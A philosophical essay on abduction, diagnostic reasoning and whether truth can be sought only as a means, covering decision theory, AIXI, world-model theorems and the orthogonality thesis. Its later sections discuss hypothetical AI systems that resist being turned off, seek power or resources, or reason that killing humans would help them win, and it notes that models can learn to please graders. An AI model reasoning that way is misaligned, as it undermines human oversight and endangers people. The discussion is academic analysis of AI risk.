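A technician can often inspect a part before deciding whether to replace it. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013; originally published 1996) shows that the order then depends on the cost of inspection, because the owner must pay for the one necessary repair anyway. Suppose a £40 vibration test reveals for certain whether the bearing is worn. The bearing's figure falls from £938 to £75, so the technician should test it before working on the breaker. The expected total falls from £412 to £361, mainly because the technician no longer clears a clean inlet when the bearing is at fault.

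In *Troubleshooting Under Uncertainty*, Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1994) applied similar methods to printing problems, photocopier feeders, cars and gas turbines, and reported that the resulting plans were high quality.

### Choosing the most informative measurement

Many diagnostic programs choose tests by how much they are likely to reduce uncertainty. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy,

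H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each candidate explanation. Entropy is zero when one explanation is certain and highest when all are equally probable. For each possible measurement, the General Diagnostic Engine, which de Kleer and Williams (1987) present in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, works out the possible results, how probable each is and how much entropy would remain. It then recommends the measurement with the lowest expected entropy. Planning a whole sequence of measurements would be better still, but the computation would take too long, so the program looks only one step ahead.

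In their main example, a circuit multiplies and adds some numbers. One of its two outputs should be 12 but is 10, and the other is correct. The most probable explanations are a failed adder or a failed multiplier feeding it. The program recommends measuring the wire between the two, since a wrong value there would point to the multiplier and a correct value would point to the adder.

For the pump, the entropy after the noise is 1.44 bits. The cost rule and the entropy rule then give opposite orders:

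| | Tripped breaker | Blocked inlet | Worn bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Cost of trying the repair | £20 | £150 | £500 |
| Cost divided by probability | £120 | £500 | £938 |
| Expected entropy afterwards, in bits | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The entropy rule favours testing the bearing because the odds are nearly even, so either result will be informative. This is Peirce's strategy for twenty questions. De Kleer and Williams assume that every measurement costs the same, which is reasonable when measuring means touching a probe to different points on a circuit board. Later work by Siddiqi and Huang also defines the cost of a diagnosis as the number of measurements. The assumption fails for the pump, as it does for medical AI systems whose tests differ in price.

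Dividing the expected information by the price would put the breaker first again, but this still ignores how the information will be used. Suppose the technician knows that the bearing is worn but not which of four equally probable kinds of wear it has. The remaining uncertainty is 2 bits, more than there was about the original fault. If the same new part fixes all four, an owner who only wants the pump running should pay nothing to find out which it is, but an owner who wants the next bearing to last longer might pay a good deal. A well-known theorem shows that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision, but evidence that costs money is worth buying only if it could change what somebody does.

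Breese and Heckerman build this into their method, which treats diagnosis as a means to repairing the device. Before recommending an extra observation, their program adds the observation's price to the expected cost of the repairs that would follow each possible result, and checks whether the total is lower than the expected cost of repair without it.

### When the best explanation is good enough

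A program that looks for the true fault also needs a rule for when to stop measuring. De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping once the probability of one explanation approaches a threshold such as 0.9, and setting the threshold higher if a wrong diagnosis would be expensive. Their own example shows that this rule can accept a wrong diagnosis. After three measurements, the program assigns a probability of 0.942 to the explanation that a particular adder has failed. That adder is working, but two other parts have failed, and their errors cancel at the output that looked correct. Two more measurements raise the probability of the true explanation to 0.970.

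Philosophers have reached a similar requirement by considering the problem of the bad lot. Alan Musgrave proposed in 1988 that the best explanation must also be satisfactory before anyone infers that it is true, and Lipton proposed in 1993 that it must be good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both conditions need a criterion for being satisfactory or good enough, and that there still isn't one. Theo Kuipers avoids the problem by inferring only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals. That inference is safer, but the technician can't use it to decide whether to order a new bearing.

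Decision theory can supply part of the missing criterion. Let p be the probability of the explanation, a the loss from accepting it if it is false, and b the loss from not accepting it if it is true. Accepting it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × a, and not accepting it has an expected loss of p × b. Accepting is at least as good when

(1 − p) × a ≤ p × b, which means p ≥ a / (a + b)

If wrongly accepting the worn bearing explanation is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold is 0.5 and its probability of 0.53 is high enough to accept it. If wrongly accepting it is nine times as bad, perhaps because the owner would shut down the whole station to replace the part, the threshold is 0.9 and the same evidence is not enough.

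An explanation that passes the threshold may still be worth testing. If each mistake would cost £100, accepting the worn bearing has an expected loss of about £47, so a conclusive test is worth buying at any price below that. The threshold also applies only to probability. "Something in the pump has failed" may pass easily but explain very little, so a reasoner who wants understanding also needs a standard for how much an explanation must explain.

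### Rudner and Jeffrey on accepting hypotheses

If the threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be, then accepting a hypothesis seems to involve a value judgement. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this is true throughout science. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner concluded that values enter the scientific work itself. Others had already pointed out that scientists use values to choose their problems, but critics could answer that this choice comes before the work begins.

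In one of his examples, the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs much stronger evidence than the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. If passing a lethal drug is 999 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the formula above requires a probability of 0.999. Rudner also asked how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk, a term Henschen credits to Carl Hempel in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*.

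Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting hypotheses would require value judgements and concluded that scientists should not accept them at all. Suppose a laboratory's test of a sample makes it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor may want to give the vaccine to children, and a vet may want to give it to pet monkeys. The probability might be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children. If the laboratory accepts or rejects the hypothesis for every use, its decision will be wrong for one of them. Adopting the strictest standard would stop the vet from using vaccine that is safe enough for monkeys. Jeffrey argued that the laboratory should instead report the probability and let each of them decide. He thought the problem was even worse for scientific laws, which people use in so many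 different decisions that no single figure could represent how serious a mistake would be.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.53 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.53. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious against his view. He also admitted that his view does not closely match ordinary scientific practice. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

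Jeffrey's answer seems right about the number itself. A program can calculate 0.53 and display it without deciding that 0.53 is correct. But somebody had to decide that the maintenance records were reliable enough to supply the likelihoods and that three possible faults were enough to consider. A mistake in either decision could harm anyone who relied on the result, so Rudner's argument still applies to both.

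Reporting a probability is also enough only if someone else will make the decision. A program that advises the owner can stop at 0.53, but one with authority to order parts must decide whether to order the bearing. Jeffrey would say that such a program can choose an action without ever accepting a hypothesis. In principle, it could calculate the expected utility of every action directly from its probabilities. In practice, people and machines treat many things as settled because they cannot reconsider everything at each step. Once the technician has replaced the bearing and the pump has run for a month, there is little point in tracking a small probability that the fault was something else.

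### Believing an explanation without comparing it

The thresholds discussed so far apply to an explanation that has already been ranked above its rivals. Davey (2023), in *On Inferring Explanations and Inference to the Best Explanation*, argues that many good inferences involve no comparison. In one example, a man comes home to find his houseplant in pieces, with paw prints around it and his dog cowering in the corner with soil on its nose. He infers that the dog tore up the plant. In another, someone finds a scrap of paper that exactly fits the missing corner of a page in a book on the desk, and infers that it came from that page.

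Davey wants a way around the problem of the bad lot that does not require judging rival explanations nobody has thought of. He thinks the dog's owner avoids the problem because the evidence directly justifies his belief, given what the owner knows about dogs and plants. Davey calls this immediate explanatory inference.

Davey holds that the owner's justification for blaming the dog involves no comparison of rival explanations, not even one too fast to notice, and no general rule about explanations. He denies that the case is like multiplication, where most people answer 48 at once when asked for six times eight, although the justification for the answer is a calculation. The owner's belief can still be wrong, and if he learns of a local burglar who uproots houseplants and frames dogs, he will have to look for more evidence.

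The examples convincingly describe what people may reasonably do, and they fit Peirce's guess about the governor under the canopy. But rival explanations may still play a part in the justification. The owner knows that burglars who wreck plants are extremely rare, and if they were common, the same paw prints would not justify the same belief. A Bayesian would say that his background knowledge already includes the comparison with rivals. Davey could correctly answer that relying on this knowledge is different from using it to judge a list of rivals, but that makes the disagreement smaller than it first appears.

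Davey's view also gives little help to someone building a diagnostic program, because he says that only vague rules of thumb can be stated for when such an inference is legitimate. A technician who hears grinding and at once believes that the bearing is worn may feel as sure as the dog's owner, but according to the recorded figures would be wrong almost half the time. A designer could check how often a program's immediate conclusions are true, and let it act on them in the kinds of cases where they are reliable enough. How reliable they must be again depends on how serious a mistake would be. The dog's owner, for example, would need more evidence to give the dog away than to scold it.

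### Where the costs and losses come from

Purposes affect abduction most plainly in testing and acceptance, where the formulas represent them as numbers. Without values for c, a and b, nobody can say which repair to try first or whether 0.53 is enough to accept an explanation.

The formulas work for any aim for which those values are available. Kalagnanam and Henrion admit that their mechanics may not have been trying to save time. Over the years, the mechanics may have settled on the test orders that earned them the most money, taking as long over each diagnosis as a customer would tolerate. A program could also calculate the best order for that aim, but the motorcycle's owner would have good reason to want a program with a different aim.

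The calculations don't require the reasoner to have chosen the aim. Nyrup's model can use either the goals the inquirer has or the goals the inquirer ought to have. Designers could also count only the gains from accepting truths and rejecting falsehoods, leaving out all practical benefits. Rudner's argument shows that somebody must judge how bad each mistake would be, and in the pump example, the owner can do this.

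An owner who says only "Find out why the pump stopped" gives no value for a or b. The program can ask for them or infer them, as it can with the choice of contrast. Its estimate of what the owner values can be right or wrong, like any other factual judgement, and the program can be more or less sure of it.

The owner's values may be bad. If a village drinks the water but the owner cares only about the repair bill, the program may accept "the water is still safe" on evidence that no villager would consider sufficient. It would be reasoning correctly from the losses it was given, so the remedy would be to count the villagers' losses as well.

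## Whether truth can be sought only as a means

The pump's owner wants the true explanation only for what it would bring, such as running water, a warranty payment or a smaller bill. A critic may say that a good explainer must value truth for its own sake, because someone who values it only as a means will abandon it as soon as a falsehood is more useful.

### Evidence that serves no goal

Epistemic rationality is, roughly, believing what one's evidence supports and not believing what it makes improbable. On the instrumental view, epistemic rationality is a kind of instrumental rationality, and people should follow their evidence because doing so is a good means to something they want. The view explains the authority of evidence by its usefulness, without supposing that evidence also has authority of its own.

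Thomas Kelly argued against the view in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003). A seminar handout, *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), lists his examples. He has no interest in whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed or whether a certain street in Bakersfield, California, is one-way. There are also films whose endings he would rather not know. If a reliable friend tells him one of those endings, Kelly has good reason to believe it, although the belief serves none of his goals and defeats one. So the reason does not seem to depend on his goals.

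One reply is that beliefs by their nature aim at truth, so anyone who forms a belief about the film takes on that aim. Kelly answers that hearts have the aim of pumping blood, but it doesn't follow that everyone with a heart has the aim of having a heart that pumps blood.

In *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Willoughby (2022) replies by comparing following the evidence to being healthy. Health helps with almost everything people want to do, so they have reason to look after it even if they never think about it, and following the evidence is useful in the same broad way. Suppose Max has missed the last episode of his favourite series and a colleague tells him which character dies. Max didn't want to know, but if he refuses to believe it he will offend the colleague and look foolish, and a habit of ignoring evidence would harm him when more was at stake.

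Critics can then imagine a version of Max whose only goal is to believe that the character survived. Willoughby accepts that this Max has no reason to follow the evidence. He suggests that philosophers tend to judge otherwise because following the evidence is almost always useful, so people treat it as required without exception.

Willoughby doubts that anyone has ever had just one goal. A machine might come closer to this than a person, but even a machine with a single final goal would not be in Max's position. Bostrom's imagined system for counting the grains of sand on Boracay would have to reach the island, find power and keep its instruments working, and true beliefs would help it do all of these. The imagined Max is unusual because his goal concerns his own belief, so no fact about the series can help or hinder him. A designer who wants a program to follow the evidence therefore has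 good reason not to reward it for holding a particular belief.

Valuing truth for its own sake has difficulties too. The philosopher Stephen Grimm imagines someone who idly counts the specks of dust on a desk and carelessly concludes that there are eighteen. If only truths about matters of interest have value, it is hard to say what is wrong with this belief. But if all truths have value, then the truth about the exact number of specks has value, which Grimm finds deeply implausible. A program that valued every truth for its own sake would also have more puzzles than it could pursue, as would a program whose goal was to predict every reading.

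Kelly's examples show that evidence can support a belief that nobody has any use for. But they concern what people ought to believe, and a designer needs to know whether a program will believe what the evidence supports. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* points out that instrumental rationality governs intentions, and that beliefs are not intentions. The goal of mending a pump can lead a technician to inspect the bearing, but it cannot determine whether the bearing is worn, so something else has to turn what the technician sees into a belief.

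### Pollock's regress

The American philosopher John Pollock argues in *Rational Cognition*, a draft of a book, that this something else cannot be more reasoning about what to do, because such practical reasoning presupposes facts that it cannot supply. Suppose the technician used practical reasoning to decide whether to believe that the bearing is worn. The technician would have to consider what would follow from holding that belief, which requires other beliefs, for example about what a new bearing costs. Choosing those beliefs by practical reasoning would require still more beliefs, and so on without end.

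Pollock adds that the two kinds of reasoning treat ties differently. If two equally trustworthy people disagree about whether it is raining, a listener should suspend judgement. But someone who has to choose between two equally good actions should pick one at random, unlike the donkey in the medieval story, which starved because it could not choose between two bales of hay.

The regress is a good argument against treating every belief as a choice, but it doesn't apply to a program that forms its beliefs by a built-in procedure. When the diagnostic program detects grinding, it applies Bayes' rule and raises the probability of a worn bearing to 0.53. It does not first evaluate whether a higher probability would be useful, so the regress never starts. Pollock himself allows that the whole point of forming beliefs may be to guide action.

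His argument implies that the part of such a program that forms beliefs has to respond to evidence and not to the benefits of believing. A planner that adds expected reward to plausibility breaks this rule if someone uses it for diagnosis. The rule is harder to follow in a language model, because the same network forms beliefs and chooses actions, and training can teach it to give answers that its grader will approve of.

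If having a part built to track the evidence counts as valuing truth for its own sake, then a few lines of arithmetic would be enough to meet the requirement that a reasoner value truth in this way. The requirement could then no longer be used to show that instrumental reasoners are unable to perform abduction.

### What free evidence is worth

A procedure for forming beliefs can use only the evidence it receives. The well-known theorem about free evidence, which the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, shows why a reasoner with no interest in truth for its own sake would still want more. Let *s* be a possible state of the world, *a* an action and *e* a possible piece of evidence. Good's theorem is that

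maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s) ≤ Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s)

The left side is the expected utility of choosing the best action now, and the right side is the expected utility of learning *e* at no cost before choosing.

The proof compares waiting for the evidence with taking *a\**, the action that looks best now. Whatever evidence *e* the reasoner learns, it can still choose *a\**, so the best action given *e* must be at least as good as *a\** is given *e*. Averaged over all possible evidence, the expected utility of *a\** is the same as it is now. So waiting cannot lower expected utility, and it raises expected utility if some possible evidence would make another action strictly better.

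Suppose again that the technician has time for one repair and that success scores 1. Without knowing whether the pump made a grinding noise, the technician should reset the breaker, which has an expected utility of 0.5. If the neighbour can say whether there was a noise, the technician will replace the bearing if there was and reset the breaker if not, which raises the chance of success to 0.16 + 0.45 = 0.61. If the owner only wants to catch a worn bearing before the warranty expires, the technician will open the bearing housing whatever the neighbour says. The expected utility stays at 0.2, so the neighbour's answer is worth nothing to that owner.

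The theorem also has conditions, and free evidence can do harm when they fail:

- The reasoner must update by Bayes' rule. With a bonus for the best explanation, a program would pay for the £57 bearing repair after a noise, losing £3.67 on average by its initial probabilities. Since there is a 0.30 chance of a noise, listening costs the program about £1.10.
- The evidence must not matter in itself. Max would rather not hear how his series ends, even for nothing.
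- Learning must not change the options. If an insurer demands to see the result of any inspection, an owner who has the pump inspected may no longer be able to buy cover at the ordinary price.
- The reasoner must maximise expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak has shown that people who give extra weight to bad outcomes, in a way that expected utility theory forbids, can have grounds for refusing free evidence.

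Real inquiry also takes money and time, as the choice of tests for the pump showed. Even so, Good's theorem answers much of the critic's worry, because a reasoner that meets the theorem's conditions never expects to gain by avoiding evidence, whatever its final goal.

### An ideal seeker of reward

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter took the idea to its limit in 2000 with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that does nothing but maximise a reward. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing its observations and rewards. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so one that is ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times the weight. AIXI discards every program that contradicts what it has observed. It then chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

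Σ w(q) × R(q, a)

where w(q) is the weight of a remaining program *q*, and R(q, a) is the total reward that *q* predicts if AIXI takes action *a* now and follows its best plan afterwards.

AIXI always has a candidate hypothesis, provided that some program describes its world. It ranks hypotheses by their simplicity and their fit with the evidence, and gives up some reward to run a test when it expects the result to bring enough extra reward later. It need not accept any single hypothesis, because it bases its actions on all the remaining ones at once. Its predictions about the actions it actually takes become accurate over time. Its formula contains no term for truth, and its goal of maximizing reward never changes, so AIXI is relevant to the dispute over whether intelligence requires choosing one's goals.

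But no machine can run AIXI. The machine would need to consult every program, including those that run forever without producing the next observation, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of those. Hutter also defined a version that limits the length and running time of the programs, but the work doubles with each extra bit of length, so at 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ programs to try. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a practical approximation by restricting the hypotheses to a small and convenient class. It learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a reduced version of Pac-Man.

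So AIXI shows that an agent can consistently explain well for the sake of a fixed reward. It is little help in deciding how a limited reasoner should search, since it gets its candidates by listing every program. The weights on those programs also depend on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that some choices of language make AIXI expect disaster from anything except one fixed course of action, so it never tries anything else or finds out that it is wrong.

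### What capable agents must have learned

More recently, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model. A world model is an internal representation from which a system can predict what would follow from its actions.

Their environment has a finite number of states, and fixed probabilities govern what each action leads to. The agent always sees the current state, and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps. The agent must achieve every goal up to that depth with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then estimate the probability P that an action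 in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

A single goal reveals much less. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes a corridor of five positions in which a move left or right sometimes fails. The goal is to reach either end and be back at the centre on the next step. An agent that knows which direction is more reliable can do this as well as possible without knowing how reliable either is.

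The proof by Richens and colleagues uses many goals that each require such a comparison. Suppose a stalled pump restarts with an unknown probability when someone presses a button. The agent has to commit in advance to either at most k restarts in 100 presses or more than k. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 10 and "at most k" when k is 60. If its choice switches when k is about 30, an observer can infer that the probability of a restart is about 0.3.

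For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must be accurate to within about 0.02 at a depth of 10,001. But if all of an agent's goals concern only the next step, we can't infer anything about the probabilities from its choices, and it doesn't need a world model.

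Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the models that the researchers recovered from the agents' choices still had low average errors.

Work from 2026 has relaxed the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, so randomising does not let an agent avoid learning about its environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average. It also covers agents that see only part of the current state, which need memory. For example, two stopped pumps may look the same, although one made a grinding noise before it stopped and the other stopped after a storm. An agent betting on whether a new bearing will restart each pump must remember which was which.

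An earlier theorem deals with changing circumstances rather than changing goals. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent with one goal that still decides well after someone alters any part of its environment and tells it what changed. In almost all such environments, an observer can use the agent's decisions to recover the network of causes and effects that bears on its goal. When the decisions fall slightly short of the best ones, the errors in the recovered network grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall.

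Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has had a new treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and has side effects, so the same symptoms now indicate different risks. To keep judging well without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. The proof assumes that the decision does not change the patients' condition, though Richens and Everitt expect they can remove this restriction.

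### From a world model to an explanation

Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires understanding, by which they mean a causal model of the system. Such a model contains much of what is needed to explain why a particular event happened, but an agent can predict the results of its actions perfectly without having that explanation.

Suppose half of all stalled pumps restart after someone presses the reset button, and half of those left alone restart too. At least two mechanisms would produce these figures:

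| | Half of the pumps | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First mechanism | Restart whether or not anyone resets them | Do not restart either way |
| Second mechanism | Restart only if someone resets them | Restart only if left alone |

A technician resets a pump and it starts. Under one mechanism it would have started anyway, while under another it started because of the reset. Even an agent that knows exactly how likely the pump is to start with and without a reset cannot tell from those probabilities which mechanism is at work. Nayebi proves that the probabilities of what follows from each action do not, in general, determine what would have happened in the same case if the agent had acted otherwise.

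This gap in its knowledge does not matter to an agent that only wants pumps to start, because resetting and waiting work equally often. It would matter if the owner paid technicians only for resets that made a difference. An agent that approved those payments would have to find out how the pumps work, perhaps by opening one. In Nayebi's theorems, too, agents have to learn only the distinctions their tasks depend on.

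Richens and colleagues add that their theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model. It does not show that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. A system might therefore act on a causal relation that an observer could extract from its choices, yet be unable to state that relation when the owner asks for an explanation.

### One goal or many

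The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman has argued that evolution gave people perceptions that are useful rather than true. In simulations he published with Justin Mark and Brian Marion in 2010, artificial agents competed for territories holding different amounts of resources. Agents that perceived how much a territory would benefit them could drive out agents that perceived how much it held. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues proved a related theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021). For randomly chosen payoffs and priors, and N possible perceptions, a strategy tuned to fitness beats one tuned to truth with probability at least (N − 3)/(N − 1). This lower bound is 0.78 for ten perceptions and 0.98 for a hundred.

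However, the strategy that represents truth in this theorem is a poor one, because it finds the most probable state of the world and acts as if that were certain. A technician who did the same after the grinding noise would start with the £500 bearing and ignore the £20 breaker. A reasoner that keeps all its probabilities and maximises expected utility would do as well as the fitness strategy, which also chooses by expected payoff. The theorem therefore counts against acting on a single best guess, not against having accurate probabilities.

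The simulations raise a more serious difficulty, because the agents could distinguish only so much and had a fixed way of benefiting from what they saw. Imagine a water tank with a sensor that can show two colours:

| Water level | Is it safe? | Which valve should open? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty | No | Inlet |
| Fairly low | Yes | Inlet |
| Fairly high | Yes | Outlet |
| Nearly overflowing | No | Outlet |

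If the only goal is to sound an alarm, the best sensor shows green for the two middle water levels and red for the lowest and highest. But nobody could tell from it whether the tank held a lot of water or a little. A sensor that separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones would show the amount more accurately but would be useless as an alarm.

If the same sensor also has to control the valves, it needs four colours, one for each level, and it then represents the level correctly. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in simulated evolution. As the number of independent goals increased, the difference between perception tuned to usefulness and perception tuned to truth disappeared. The result depends on perception staying the same when the goal changes. A stick,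 for example, looks much the same to someone who wants firewood as to someone who wants a weapon. If the tank's sensor could switch its colours to suit each goal, two colours would always be enough.

The case for seeking truth as a means therefore depends heavily on variety, which can come from instrumental goals or circumstances as well as final goals. Bostrom's sand-counter has many instrumental goals, and the doctor on the new ward faces changing circumstances. A controller that only ever sounds an alarm has almost no variety of any kind. It can do its work while representing very little about the tank correctly, so it shouldn't be relied on to explain a flood.

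Variety also favours truth only about matters that affect some goal. The agents in these theorems and simulations would have no reason to get the number of dust specks right. This limit seems acceptable for an explainer, as long as someone who wants an unusual fact explained can make explaining it one of the explainer's goals.

### Explaining as a means

Explaining one thing can be a means to finding the truth about another. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2015), in *Inference to the Best Explanation (IBE) Versus Explaining for the Best Inference*, argue that looking for an explanation can improve people's other inferences, even when the explanation they reach is false.

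Their main evidence comes from a 2014 study by Caren Walker and colleagues. Children saw one block that made a toy work, a second that looked the same but didn't make it work, and a third that looked different but did. The experimenters then revealed a hidden part inside the first block and asked which of the others was likely to contain the same part. Children who had not been asked to explain anything chose the block with the same effect 40 per cent of the time. Among children who had explained why each block did or did not work, even those who mostly appealed to the blocks' appearance chose it 53 per cent of the time, although their explanation was wrong and gave them no reason to choose it.

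Some of the groups in this comparison were very small, and one kind of explanation raised the figure only to 45 per cent. But other experiments suggest how explaining might help. Children who had to explain how a set of gears worked were better at choosing a replacement gear that would make it run, but worse at remembering the colour of the missing one. Adults who tried to explain how a toilet or a zip works found they understood it less well than they had thought. Students who explained a text about blood circulation to themselves often got it wrong, but later sentences could then contradict their explanations and reveal the mistakes.

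A diagnostic program might benefit in similar ways. If it has to explain the grinding noise, it may compare this stoppage with earlier ones and notice that they all followed a delivery of cheap grease, even if its first explanation was a loose bolt. A program that didn't value explanations for their own sake would then still have a reason to produce them. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo also cite experiments in which explaining made learning worse, apparently because people clung to a false explanation. An instrumental reasoner could track when explaining improves its predictions and stop when it doesn't, whereas one that valued explanations for their own sake would have a reason to continue.

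## Whether the reasoner must choose its own goals

An instrumental reasoner can't give up the final goals that other people set for it, whereas a technician sent to find out why a pump stopped can decide that the job is pointless and abandon it. Some philosophers think that a truly intelligent system must be able to question its goals. If they are right, a system that can't do so may also lack something it needs for abduction.

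### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known statement of the opposite view is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

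Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex to use and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. His theoretical example is AIXI, an ideal reward-seeker that works with whatever reward it is given. Since no machine can run AIXI, he imagines an equally powerful agent that has some goal G and designs a machine to pursue G in the real world. Anyone who rejects the thesis must hold that, for some G, even this designer would fail. They must also hold that a human society would fail given a million years, even if it were highly motivated, for example by a powerful being's threat to destroy everyone if they did not succeed.

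People working under such a threat would have to explain why each prototype failed, and there is no obvious reason they would be worse at this than volunteers. But they would still have their own goal of staying alive, which would give them a reason to take on the project. The example therefore shows that people can perform abduction for an imposed subgoal, but not whether a reasoner could do so if somebody else had also set its final goals.

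### Widening the frame

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for one kind of intelligence and doubt it for another. They examine a common argument about the danger of AI, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI may well become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can accompany any goals.
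3. So superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes meaning between them, which would make the argument invalid. The first premise is about general intelligence of the human kind, only much greater, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

If it means general intelligence throughout, the second premise looks doubtful. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result, so a system that far exceeded human abilities should be able to do the same.

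If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, the first premise is doubtful. Programs already play Go better than any person and threaten nobody, because their reasoning covers only the board. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it works out that it would win more games with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. To work this out, the computer has to widen its frame, the set of considerations it treats as relevant, beyond chess moves. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could widen its frame this far would not go on to consider whether its goal was worth having.

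Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and his problem stays the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon argue that calling both problem solvers misses the difference between working well within one frame and moving among many.

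They also imagine a vastly improved Go program and list thoughts that the argument about danger needs it to have, along with others that it supposedly cannot have:

| Thoughts the program is supposed to reach | Thoughts it is supposed not to reach |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
| I cannot win if someone turns me off. | Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. |
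| Killing all humans would improve my chances. | Some things are more important than my winning at Go. |

Müller and Cannon see no principled reason to draw the line there. They don't conclude that AI is safe, because a capable instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. They also acknowledge that they may have overlooked a sound argument. Their paper is about frames, goals and danger, and does not discuss abduction.

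### From frames to abduction

Someone who wanted to use their reasoning to show that abduction requires freedom over one's goals could argue like this:

1. Abduction sometimes requires a reasoner to widen its frame.
2. A reasoner that can widen its frame as far as abduction requires can also reflect on its final goals.
3. A reasoner that can reflect on its final goals can revise them.
4. So abduction requires a reasoner that can revise its final goals.

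The first step and the mention of abduction in the second are additions to Müller and Cannon's argument. The rest adapts what they say about general intelligence.

The first step is plausible. The pump's controller had failed, a possibility nobody had listed, so the technician had to look beyond the three familiar faults. If the controller had been working, the next candidates might have been the electricity company or a visitor with a key.

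The second step is weaker. The controller, the electricity company and the visitor are all possible causes of the stoppage, and a reasoner looking for the cause has reason to consider them for that purpose alone. Whether the village ought to have a pump is not a possible cause, so the search can widen greatly without reaching it. The line between the two is not arbitrary, because the question the reasoner is trying to answer determines where it falls.

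The general is also a less helpful example than she first appears. She gives up a battle to help win the war, which remains her goal throughout and which, in most countries, a government would have set for her. She can redefine her problem many times a day and still be reasoning about means to an end she did not choose.

Even so, a mind that can explain very difficult things might also be able to question its goals, just as anyone who can read a repair manual can also read a novel. If the two abilities always occurred together, and questioning goals always led to changing them, no instrumental reasoner could explain very difficult things. The third step therefore matters, and critics of Müller and Cannon have concentrated on it.

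### Judging a goal by the goal one has

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its final goal, but he expects it to keep that goal in most cases. Suppose its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Because it still has the paperclip goal, it will judge both goals by how many paperclips they lead to, and it will usually find that keeping its current goal leads to more.

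The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent system couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal" all along. He later admits that this answer is partly circular, since it assumes that a system can have a stable final goal of simply making paperclips. Such a goal would be impossible if there were an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then be compelled to act on. He doubts that all these conditions hold but does not rule it out.

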